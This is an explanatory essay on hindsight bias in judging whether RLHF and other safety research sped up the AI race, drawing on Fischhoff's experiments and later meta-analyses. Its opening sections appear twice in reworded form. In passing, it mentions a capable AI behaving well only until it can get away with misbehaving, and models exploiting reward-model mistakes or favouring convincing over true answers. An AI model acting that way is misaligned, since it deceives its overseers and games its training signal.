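# Hindsight bias in judging whether safety research accelerated AI capabilities

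## What do people claim when they say safety research started the AI race?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how likely or foreseeable an outcome was after learning that it happened. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. It matters whenever people judge others' past decisions, including, for some years now, in an argument about artificial intelligence.

AI safety research, also called alignment research, tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers usually contrast it with work on capabilities, meaning what the systems can do. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that follows instructions in ordinary language, and the competition among AI companies in investment, releases and training, which people call the race, grew much fiercer. ChatGPT was built partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that came out of safety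 research. Critics, many of them safety researchers themselves, now say that RLHF started the race or sped it up, and that its developers should have foreseen this. Some say the same of constitutional AI, a later method in which much of the feedback comes from an AI system that follows a written list of principles. The critics know what happened after November 2022, but the researchers did not when they chose their projects.

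### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word) in a huge amount of text. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Pretraining gives the model a great deal of knowledge but no settled habit of answering questions. If someone types "Why do steel ships float?", the model may well continue with "Why do balloons rise?" and more questions, because a line like that often comes from a school worksheet.

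Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest remedy. People write or choose good answers to the ship question and thousands of others, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers word by word, just as it earlier learned to predict web pages. The model learns by imitation that an answer follows a question.

In RLHF people compare answers instead of writing them. The model produces two replies to the ship question. Answer A is "Because steel is lighter than water." Answer B is "Because the hull is mostly air, which makes the whole ship lighter than the same volume of water." A person reads both and picks B. After many such choices the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score that fits them. The usual rule converts the gap between two scores into a predicted choice:

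P(person prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a two-point lead for B gives about 88%. Training shifts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

Then the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which works by trial and error, makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers generally subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from the model they started with. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without this penalty, training produces answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

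A comparison gives information about both the bad answer and the good one, whereas a written example only shows what to do. Developers can also use both methods, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its InstructGPT models on written examples and then applied RLHF. So the question about RLHF's effect is what it added to a model already fine-tuned on written examples.

Paul Christiano (2023), the person most closely associated with RLHF, explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* why he saw it as safety work. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected this simple version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with misbehaving. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before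 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, and he wanted to clear that obstacle so that people would work on the harder ones. Not everyone accepts that the method helps. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the objection that RLHF favours whatever people find convincing over what is true. The dispute over RLHF starts from the fact that, whether or not it helps with safety, a model that does what its users like is also a better product.

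### From 2017 to ChatGPT

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017. He considered using algorithm-generated feedback in his first experiment, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human judgements would be more compelling. In the resulting paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), people compared short clips of simulated robots and video games. In mid-2017 Christiano also tried the idea on a small language model, with help from his colleague Alec Radford, but found the prototype too unpromising to scale up.

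Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher, had more conviction about language models. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, while colleagues were building GPT-2, OpenAI's second GPT model. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2020 the team published a paper on summarisation, for which people compared pairs of summaries. The team also measured how summaries get worse when training optimises too hard for the reward model's score. Christiano thought the method looked ready for use in products, and some of the team began using it in them. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

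In early 2022, OpenAI released InstructGPT, a set of versions of GPT-3 (the much larger successor to GPT-2) trained to follow instructions. ChatGPT also drew on WebGPT, a system that browsed the internet to answer questions. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's early researchers, worked on it. In *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field, former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo quotes a member of the team who described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

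OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application they could recall. In February 2023 Microsoft added an OpenAI chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival, Bard.

The product came out more than five years after the 2017 paper, and by then Christiano, Irving and Amodei had all left OpenAI. Irving was leading an RLHF chatbot project at DeepMind, and Amodei was running Anthropic, which he had co-founded and which was training its own assistants. The decisions to publish a paper about simulated robots and to release a free chatbot were made by different people who knew different things. Anyone who claims that "the researchers should have known" has to specify which person they mean and at what date.

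### Four claims in one sentence

Somebody who says that safety research started the AI race may mean any or all of the following.

1. Contribution: the research was among the causes of the race.
2. Counterfactual difference: without the research, the race would have come later or been weaker.
3. Foreseeability: the researchers could reasonably have expected this, given what they knew at the time.
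4. Blame: they did wrong by going ahead.

Whether safety research contributed to the race is a question of technical and business history, and the evidence is which methods went into ChatGPT, where they came from, and what investors and rival companies were responding to. Contribution is the easiest of the four claims to establish, because so many things contributed. In an argument with a critic under his post, Christiano listed some of the other contributors: the existence of OpenAI, the surprising effectiveness of the transformer (the network design behind these models), Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively, and Microsoft's willingness to invest.

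Showing that safety research made a counterfactual difference requires evidence about what would have happened without it. If two children throw stones at a window, and the first stone breaks it just before the second passes through the empty frame, the first child broke the window, but it would have been broken anyway. For RLHF, the second stone might be another laboratory that would have developed the method, or a cheaper technique that would have done nearly as well, so the relevant evidence is about rivals' plans and how well the substitutes worked. The size of the difference also matters, because few people would feel the same about starting a race a week earlier as about starting it five years earlier.

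Evidence that an effect was large doesn't show that it was foreseeable, since a large effect can still surprise everyone. Judging foreseeability requires papers, posts, messages and forecasts dated before the outcome. It also requires specifying what people could have foreseen. They could easily have expected users to like models trained to please them, since that was close to the point of the method, without making the much more specific prediction that a free chat window would draw 100 million people in about two months and alarm Google.

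Judging blame also involves reasons and values. A doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects foresees them, contributes to them and makes a difference to whether they occur, but may still have done the right thing if the drug was worth it. A person can also be to blame when not all of the other three claims are true. The lookout in a burglary is guilty even if the gang could have replaced him within the hour and he made no difference. A driver who never checks the mirror is to blame for a collision he did not foresee, though it matters that he could have foreseen it.

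So someone can consistently accept that safety research contributed to the race and reject the other claims. They could believe that RLHF went into ChatGPT and ChatGPT set off the race, but also that training on a good set of written dialogues would have produced much the same chatbot within months, that nobody in 2017 had grounds to expect any of this, and that the people involved had decent reasons for what they did.

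### Who claims what

Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thinks others would have developed RLHF anyway, and he stands by his decision. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and was the critic in that exchange, makes the first three claims. He attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, denies that the same thing was bound to happen anyway, and says he had spent two years arguing that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Ngo makes the contribution claim about OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He blames the field more for the self-serving reasoning he thinks people used to justify the acceleration than for the acceleration itself, which he is not confident was bad. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agrees in reply to Ngo that much safety work has made AI more commercially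 valuable and so sped up its development. But he says he would have made Christiano's choices himself, and he wants a careful accounting of the benefits before he calls the result bad.

Ngo quotes two journalists who make the charge from outside the field. Sebastian Mallaby makes the contribution claim in *The Infinity Machine*, where he calls the aggressive scaling that he says Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured the "starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Karen Hao makes the counterfactual claim in its most extreme form in *Empire of AI*, writing that OpenAI's costly models and the race they sparked "could only ever have arisen from the one place".

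Ngo broadly agrees with both quotations but disputes the details. Christiano told him that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo thinks that Hao underrates the steady fall in the cost of computing, which would have let others build such models. A larger problem is that both quotations are about scaling, the practice of training ever bigger models, rather than RLHF. The two were connected, though, since Irving recalled that his team struggled to get language models to follow instructions and concluded that they needed stronger models, and Amodei argued that bigger models would help alignment research. Christiano thinks that safety-minded people helping to train language models makes a stronger case for harm than RLHF does. "Safety research" in the charge can therefore mean either a technique or whatever safety-minded people were doing at the time, and evidence about their other work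 does not settle anything about the technique.

### Where hindsight gets in

The claim that safety research contributed to the AI race is the least vulnerable to hindsight bias, because people can check which methods went into a product. The other three claims are vulnerable to it in different ways.

Counterfactual difference is hard to judge because we know what happened in detail and can only sketch the alternatives. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave the name creeping determinism to the sense that what happened was bound to happen. Applied to the race as a whole, that sense favours the researchers, because it suggests that ChatGPT or something like it was coming whatever they did. But a person can also feel that each step leading to the race was indispensable, and then the race looks impossible without RLHF. Ngo, who has the researchers' defenders in mind, proposes that the field treat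 appeals to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate as rationalisation, unless the person making them has shown a good deal of integrity. The claim that the race would have been much weaker without RLHF also describes a world nobody has observed, and I see no reason to exempt it from the same suspicion.

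## What do people claim when they say safety research started the AI race?

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. It matters whenever people judge others' past decisions, and for some years it has mattered in an argument about artificial intelligence.

AI safety research, or alignment research, tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers usually contrast it with work on capabilities, meaning what the systems can do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that follows instructions in ordinary language, in November 2022, AI companies competed much more fiercely in investment, releases and training. People call this competition the AI race. ChatGPT was built partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that came out of safety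 research. Critics, many of them safety researchers themselves, now say that RLHF started the race or sped it up, and that its developers should have seen this coming. Some say the same of constitutional AI, a later method in which much of the feedback comes from an AI system that follows a written list of principles. The critics know what happened after November 2022, which the researchers did not know when they chose their projects.

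### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word in a very large collection of text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Pretraining gives the model a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably make it answer questions. If someone types "Why do steel ships float?", the model may well continue with "Why do balloons rise?" and more questions, because a line like that often comes from a school worksheet.

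Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest remedy. People write or choose good answers to the ship question and thousands of others, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers word by word, as it earlier learned to predict web pages. The model learns that an answer follows a question. It learns by imitation, so somebody has to supply the examples.

In RLHF people compare answers instead of writing them. The model produces two replies to the ship question. Answer A is "Because steel is lighter than water." Answer B is "Because the hull is mostly air, which makes the whole ship lighter than the same volume of water." A person reads both and picks B. After many such choices the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score that fits them. The usual rule converts the gap between two scores into a predicted choice:

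P(person prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give a predicted 50% chance that a person chooses B, and a two-point lead for B gives about 88%. Training shifts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

The language model then answers new questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely through trial and error. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from the version they started with. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained to maximize those scores without restraint learns to give answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

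A comparison gives a model information about the bad answer as well as the good one, whereas a written example only shows it what to do. Developers can also use both methods. OpenAI fine-tuned its InstructGPT models on written examples and then applied RLHF. So the question about RLHF's effect is what it added to a model already trained on written examples.

Paul Christiano, the person most closely associated with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), explains why he saw it as safety work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected the simple version to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with something else. But most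 machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, and he wanted to clear that obstacle so that people would work on the harder ones. Not everyone accepts that RLHF helps with alignment. The *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the complaint that it favours what people find convincing over what is true. Even so, a model that does what its users like is a better product, whether or not it is safer.

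### From 2017 to ChatGPT

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017. He considered using feedback generated by an algorithm for a first experiment, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human judgements would be more compelling. The result was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which people compared short clips of simulated robots and video games. In mid-2017 Christiano also tried the idea on a small language model, with help from his colleague Alec Radford, but found the prototype too unpromising to scale up.

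Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher, had more conviction about language models. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on them in 2019, while colleagues were building GPT-2, the second in OpenAI's series of pretrained models. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In 2020 the team published a paper on summarisation, for which people compared pairs of summaries. The team also measured how quality suffers when training pushes too hard on the reward model. Christiano thought the method looked ready for use in products, and some of the team began applying it to them. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

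OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in early 2022, a set of versions of GPT-3 (the much larger successor to GPT-2) trained to follow instructions. Another line of work included WebGPT, a system that browsed the internet to answer questions, which the early OpenAI researcher John Schulman worked on. In *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the field, former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo quotes a member of the team who described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

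OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. In February 2023 Microsoft added an OpenAI chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google announced a rival, Bard.

OpenAI released ChatGPT more than five years after the 2017 paper, and by then Christiano, Irving and Amodei had all left the company. Irving was leading an RLHF chatbot project at DeepMind, and Amodei was running Anthropic, a company he had co-founded, which was training its own assistants. One group of people decided to publish a paper about simulated robots, and another group, who knew different things, decided to release a free chatbot. Anyone who claims that "the researchers should have known" has to specify which decision they mean and when it was made.

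### Four claims in one sentence

Somebody who says that safety research started the AI race may mean any or all of the following.

1. Contribution: the research was among the causes of the race.
2. Counterfactual difference: without the research, the race would have come later or been weaker.
3. Foreseeability: the researchers could reasonably have expected this, given what they knew at the time.
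4. Blame: they did wrong by going ahead.

The evidence for contribution comes from technical and business history: which methods went into ChatGPT, where they came from, and what investors and rival companies were responding to. Contribution is the easiest of the four claims to establish because so many things count as contributions. Replying to a critic under his post, Christiano listed some others, including OpenAI's existence, the surprising effectiveness of the transformer (the network design behind these models), Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively, and Microsoft's willingness to invest.

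Showing that safety research made a counterfactual difference requires evidence about what would have happened without it. Suppose two children throw stones at a window, and the first stone breaks it just before the second arrives. The first child broke the window, but it would have broken anyway. For RLHF, the second stone might be another laboratory that would have developed the method, or a cheaper technique that would have done nearly as well, so the relevant evidence is about rivals' plans and how well the substitutes worked. The size of the difference matters too, because few people would feel the same about research that started the race a week earlier and research that started it five years earlier.

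None of this shows that the effect was foreseeable, since a large effect can still take everyone by surprise. Evidence of foreseeability has to come from papers, posts, messages and forecasts dated before the outcome. A claim of foreseeability also has to specify what people could have foreseen. It was close to the point of the method that users would like models trained to please them. A person could easily have expected that without expecting the much more specific outcome that a free chat window would draw 100 million people in about two months and alarm Google.

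Blame depends on reasons and values as well. A doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects foresees them, contributes to them and makes a difference to whether they occur, but may still have done the right thing if the drug was worth it. A person can also be to blame when one of the other three claims is false. The lookout in a burglary is guilty even if he made no difference because the gang could have replaced him within the hour. A driver who never checks the mirror is to blame for a collision he did not foresee, though it matters that he could have foreseen it.

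Someone can consistently, though not necessarily correctly, accept that safety research contributed to the race and reject the other claims. They would hold that RLHF went into ChatGPT and ChatGPT set off the race, but that training on a good set of written dialogues would have produced much the same chatbot within months, that nobody in 2017 had grounds to expect any of it, and that the people involved had decent reasons for what they did.

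### Who claims what

Christiano accepts that he contributed, but only a little. He guesses that his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thinks others would have developed RLHF anyway, and he stands by his decision. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and criticized Christiano in that exchange, makes the first three claims. He attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, denies that the same thing was bound to happen anyway, and says he had spent two years arguing that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Ngo makes the contribution claim about OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He blames the field, but more for the self-serving reasoning he thinks people used to justify the acceleration than for the acceleration itself, which he is not confident was bad. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, grants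 in reply to Ngo that much safety work has sped up AI by making it more commercially valuable. But he says he would have made Christiano's choices himself, and he wants a careful accounting of the benefits before he calls the result bad.

Two authors from outside the field make this charge, and Ngo quotes both. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby claims that aggressive scaling, which he says Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured, contributed to the race. He calls it the "starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao makes the most extreme form of the counterfactual claim, that OpenAI's costly models and the race they sparked "could only ever have arisen from the one place".

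Ngo agrees with the general point of both quotations but disputes details. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo thinks Hao underrates the steady fall in the cost of computing, which would have let others build such models. A larger problem is that both quotations are about scaling, or training ever bigger models, not RLHF. Scaling and RLHF did become linked. Irving recalled that his team struggled to get language models to follow instructions and concluded that they needed stronger models, and Amodei argued that bigger models would help alignment research. Christiano thinks there is a stronger case that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train language models than by working on RLHF. "Safety research" in the charge can therefore mean a technique or whatever safety-minded people were doing at the time, and evidence about their scaling work does not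 settle anything about the technique.

### Where hindsight gets in

The claim that safety research contributed to AI products is the least vulnerable to hindsight bias, because anyone with access can check which methods went into a product. The other three claims are vulnerable in different ways.

It is hard to judge whether safety research made a counterfactual difference, because we know what happened in detail and can only roughly imagine the alternatives. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called the sense that what happened was bound to happen "creeping determinism". When people feel this about the race as a whole, it favours the researchers, because ChatGPT or something like it seems to have been coming whatever they did. But people can equally feel that each step that led to the race was indispensable, and then the race looks impossible without RLHF. Ngo, who has the researchers' defenders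 in mind, proposes that the field treat appeals to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate as rationalisation, unless the person making them has shown a good deal of integrity. The claim that the race would have been much weaker without RLHF deserves the same suspicion, since it also describes a world nobody has observed.

Hindsight distorts judgments about what was foreseeable because people who know the outcome recall the warnings that came true more readily than those that did not, and they misremember what they themselves thought. When Habryka recounted his old conversations with Christiano, he added that he might have the details wrong. While writing his history, Ngo went back to a post from before ChatGPT that touched on the safety community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He now makes the same complaint, but he found that he had voted strongly against the post at the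 time. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Without the recorded vote, he might well have counted himself among the people who saw the problem early.

Outcome bias can also distort blame, even when a judge gets foreseeability right. It is the habit of rating a decision better or worse because of how it turned out, even though the decider knew the same things either way. In this case, only part of the outcome is known. The race happened, but nobody yet knows whether starting it earlier will prove to have been a disaster, a benefit or something in between, and Ngo and Marks, who agree on much of the history, both leave that open. Two people could accept the same account of what the researchers knew in 2017 or 2020 and still blame them differently because one expects the race to end worse.

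## How does knowing the outcome change what seems to have been foreseeable?

Nobody can tell from a judgement alone whether hindsight has influenced it. A critic who now says that RLHF's commercial effects were obvious in 2020 may be right. To test for hindsight bias, psychologists randomly assign people to two groups, give both groups the same information about an event, and tell only one group how it ended. Both groups then estimate how likely that ending was beforehand. If the people who know the ending rate it as more likely, the difference must come from knowing the ending.

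### Readers who knew the ending

The founding experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper. Students in Israel read about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the passage, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but were brave and fought on ground that suited their raids, while the older British commanders were used to plains where the enemy ran away. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war ended, with a different ending for each group. The British won, so three of these groups were told something false. Everyone then divided 100% probability among the four possible endings, based on the information in the passage.

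| Ending | Average estimate from readers who learned no ending | Average estimate from readers who learned that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each reader's answers had to add up to 100%. The right-hand column comes from four different groups, and it adds up to 171%.

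Fischhoff found the same pattern in a second group of students who read about the Gurkhas, and in others who read about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 or about patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, readers who were told an ending gave it a higher probability than readers who weren't. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8, so knowing the ending roughly doubled the odds readers gave it. Only 2% of those told an ending called it certain, so this creeping determinism rarely made an ending seem inevitable.

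The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.78 among students who believed the British had won, 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 among those who knew no ending. So knowing the outcome changes which facts look like clues. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote a history of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." In the argument over RLHF, Christiano's opinion in 2020 that the method looked ready for products now reads like such a signal. Only documents from the time can show whether it stood out then among everything else that people at OpenAI were saying about products.

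Some of the increase might be reasonable, because an ending can teach a reader something about wars. That defence doesn't apply to two more experiments Fischhoff ran. In one, he told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. On average, they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than readers who had not been told it. In the other, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not known the ending. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Neither figure is significantly smaller than the original 10.8.

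Anyone judging the early RLHF researchers has the same task as the students in that last experiment, which is to work out how things looked to people who didn't know what the judge knows. The students apparently did this by asking how things would have looked to themselves, and the previous experiment had shown that people get that wrong too.

### Predictions about Nixon's trips

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied people's memory of predictions they had actually made. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972, students at two Israeli universities estimated the chances of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. Some time afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to fill in the same questionnaire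 with the numbers they had given before, and then to say which of the events had happened.

For events that they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. According to lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a student who had originally given an event a 50% chance typically remembered giving it a little over 70% if they thought it had happened, and a little under 40% if they thought it had not.

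The result was much weaker for events that students thought had not happened. Only 57% of the students erred in the expected direction, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and in two of the five sets of answers most students erred the other way. Fischhoff and Beyth suspect that people pay less attention to things that do not happen. If so, people in the AI dispute will remember what they said about the race, which did happen, less accurately than what they said about dangers that have not happened.

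The students also forgot that they had been surprised. As far as they knew, 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened. Yet hardly any of the events they remembered putting below 30% had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth thought this could keep people from learning, since somebody who remembers few surprises has little reason to change how he makes predictions. An obvious weakness of the study is that only 53% of the students who made predictions were in class for the second round. The researchers mailed questionnaires to the absentees, but the combined results come from about 116 people.

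### Scientific findings that look obvious

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff asked in 1977 whether people treat scientific findings in the same way. In three experiments, published as *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, people who learned a study's result tended to believe they had known all along what the scientists would find. In the first experiment, participants estimated how likely a result was to come up again, and those who knew it had already occurred once were more confident than those who only imagined that it had.

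Of the early studies, this one is closest to the task of judging research, and its result may help the researchers in the argument about RLHF. If a finding looks obvious once people know it, the method behind it looks obvious too, and it becomes easy to believe that others would have developed it anyway. Christiano believes this about RLHF, but he also remembers that other researchers doubted the method at first. He published that recollection in 2023, so it is open to the same doubts as anyone else's.

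Slovic and Fischhoff's study is an imperfect comparison, because its participants judged what an experiment would find, whereas critics of RLHF are mostly judging what companies and customers would do with a finding. It was no longer much of a surprise by 2020 that people's comparisons could train a model, but the way the public and rival companies reacted to a product was surprising.

### "I said it would happen", "it had to happen" and "I knew it would happen"

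By 2012, more than 800 scholarly papers had discussed hindsight bias, and psychologists had come to think that the term covered several different mistakes. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of that research, distinguishes three.

Memory distortion is a mistake about one's own earlier judgement. The Nixon students made this mistake, as would a voter who gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning in August 2008 but remembered after the election having given him 80%. Psychologists can detect it only if there is a record of the earlier judgement. An AI researcher would be making this mistake if they thought in 2020 that RLHF would make products slightly better but now remember having expected a boom.

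Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen. The same voter might say that, given the state of the economy in 2008, no other result was possible. Someone might say that once GPT-3 existed, a chatbot was bound to set off a race. Psychologists measure this belief by asking people how much they agree with such statements.

The third mistake is believing that one could have foreseen the event oneself, which Roese and Vohs call foreseeability. The voter says "I knew he would win", and the observer of AI says "I could see where this was going". Roese and Vohs use the term narrowly, for a person's sense of his own ability to predict, while the charge against the RLHF researchers is about what other people could reasonably have expected. Fischhoff's experiment on guessing other students' answers connects the two, because those who overrated what they would have known also overrated what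 others had known.

A person can make one of these mistakes without the others. Someone who accurately remembers his own doubts may still decide that the race was unavoidable, which favours the researchers. Someone who feels that he saw it coming will find it odd that they did not. Roese and Vohs think that people who feel they foresaw an event also tend to see it as inevitable, because an event they knew would happen seems fixed in advance, but that people can see an event as inevitable without feeling that they foresaw it. They cite experiments in which different causes affected the three mistakes separately, and they admit that the evidence for this scheme is still sparse.

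### How large is the effect?

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies of the bias and found a correlation of .17 between knowing an outcome and rating it as more likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and reported an average d of .39, where d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers within a group.

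The two figures look different mainly because they are in different units. For groups of equal size, a correlation of .17 is the same as a d of about .35. At a d of .39, there is about a 61% chance that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will have given a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who does not, assuming the estimates follow a bell curve. Without bias, the chance would be 50%.

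Hindsight bias is worth correcting for, but it can't explain away every confident claim that something was foreseeable. In the Gurkha experiment, hindsight raised the estimated chance of a British victory from one in three to slightly better than even, which still left the outcome far from obvious. So a critic who is certain that the race was predictable either has other grounds for certainty or is much more biased than the typical participant in these studies.

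Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities, can produce unusually large effects. An average that includes many such questions may therefore exaggerate the effect of hindsight on judgements about events. Selective publication could also inflate the average, since studies that find no effect are harder to publish, and only 12 of the 95 studies that Guilbault and colleagues combined were unpublished.

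Newer attempts to repeat the classic experiments have tested that worry, with mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) ran close, preregistered replications, publicly fixing their plans before collecting data. With 890 participants, they repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and found the bias again. With 608 participants, they repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment on scientific results and found an average d of 0.40, almost the same as in the 2004 analysis.

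FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, keeps an online list of replications. It lists only one replication of *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the successful one by Chen and colleagues. It lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, and classes two of them as failures. One of those two is a preregistered replication by Seda and colleagues (2025), who conclude that the 1975 experiment has low replicability.

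Fischhoff's groups had only about twenty people each, and averages from groups that small vary a lot, so the exact figure of 10.8 points is not very reliable. The direction of the effect is much better supported, by about a hundred studies with many different materials and by Chen and colleagues' larger samples.

### What makes it stronger or weaker

Roese and Vohs report that the better the story people can tell about an event, the more predictable it seems in hindsight, and that events with a clear cause produce more hindsight bias than ambiguous ones. In one experiment they describe, a computer animation of a road accident produced more than twice as much hindsight bias as text and a diagram.

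People who remember being surprised by an outcome might be less prone to hindsight bias, but the findings on this conflict. Roese and Vohs reconcile them by saying that a surprising outcome can increase the bias, but only if people then find an explanation that removes the surprise. Munnich and Ranney (2019) similarly describe hindsight bias as a case in which people feel less surprise than they should. ChatGPT's success surprised many people, and a simple explanation was soon available, namely that a method for training models to please users had produced something users liked. That explanation may well be true, but even a true explanation can make an event look predictable in hindsight.

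Roese and Vohs cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead accept that many causes may combine to produce many results, whereas people looking back start from the one result that occurred and often settle on a single cause. People also usually think of deliberate actions before mechanical or market forces. In a history of the AI race, Christiano and Amodei come to mind more easily than the falling price of computing.

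Thinking about what might have been can either reduce or increase hindsight bias. A person who only imagines a different result will find the real one less inevitable. But a person who thinks "if she had trained harder, she would have won the match" has identified a cause of the defeat, and Roese and Vohs report that this kind of thought makes the defeat seem more predictable. "Without RLHF there would have been no ChatGPT" has the same form. So a critic who thinks hard about counterfactuals, as critics of RLHF do, can end up with more hindsight bias than before.

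Psychologists who followed people's reactions to the verdicts in O. J. Simpson's criminal trial and Bill Clinton's impeachment found that the bias also grows with time. Roese and Vohs describe another experiment, in which participants repeatedly estimated the likelihood of an outcome as events unfolded, learned the outcome, and then tried to reproduce their estimates. They remembered how their confidence had grown but placed each step too early. If the same thing happens over years, someone who became convinced in 2022 that RLHF would make chatbots commercially successful might sincerely remember being convinced in 2020. That is a guess, because the whole sequence in the experiment lasted less than a minute.

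People's own part in events also affects hindsight bias, though the evidence is mixed. Several studies found less bias after bad outcomes, as if people were protecting themselves by saying nobody could have known. Others found more bias, as when Israeli supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more of it after he lost the 1999 election than his victorious opponents did. According to Roese and Vohs, one proposed explanation is that people who had some control over a bad result say they could not have seen it coming, while bystanders claim to have known.

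If that is right, the two sides of the RLHF dispute have opposite biases. Christiano and his colleagues controlled their own research, though not the release of ChatGPT, so they would tend to underrate how foreseeable the research's effects were. Critics outside the laboratories would tend to overrate it. Either side might still be correct. Motives may also matter less than this suggests, because Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded from the pattern in their data that errors in processing information were probably the main causes of hindsight bias.

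Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task affected the bias, which Roese and Vohs interpreted as showing that experts have less of it. But Guilbault and colleagues defined expertise more strictly and found no relation between expertise and the bias. In one experiment, baseball players swung real bats at simulated pitches, predicted where each ball would go, saw where it went, and then tried to recall their prediction. The expert players' memories shifted less towards the actual result than the novices' did.

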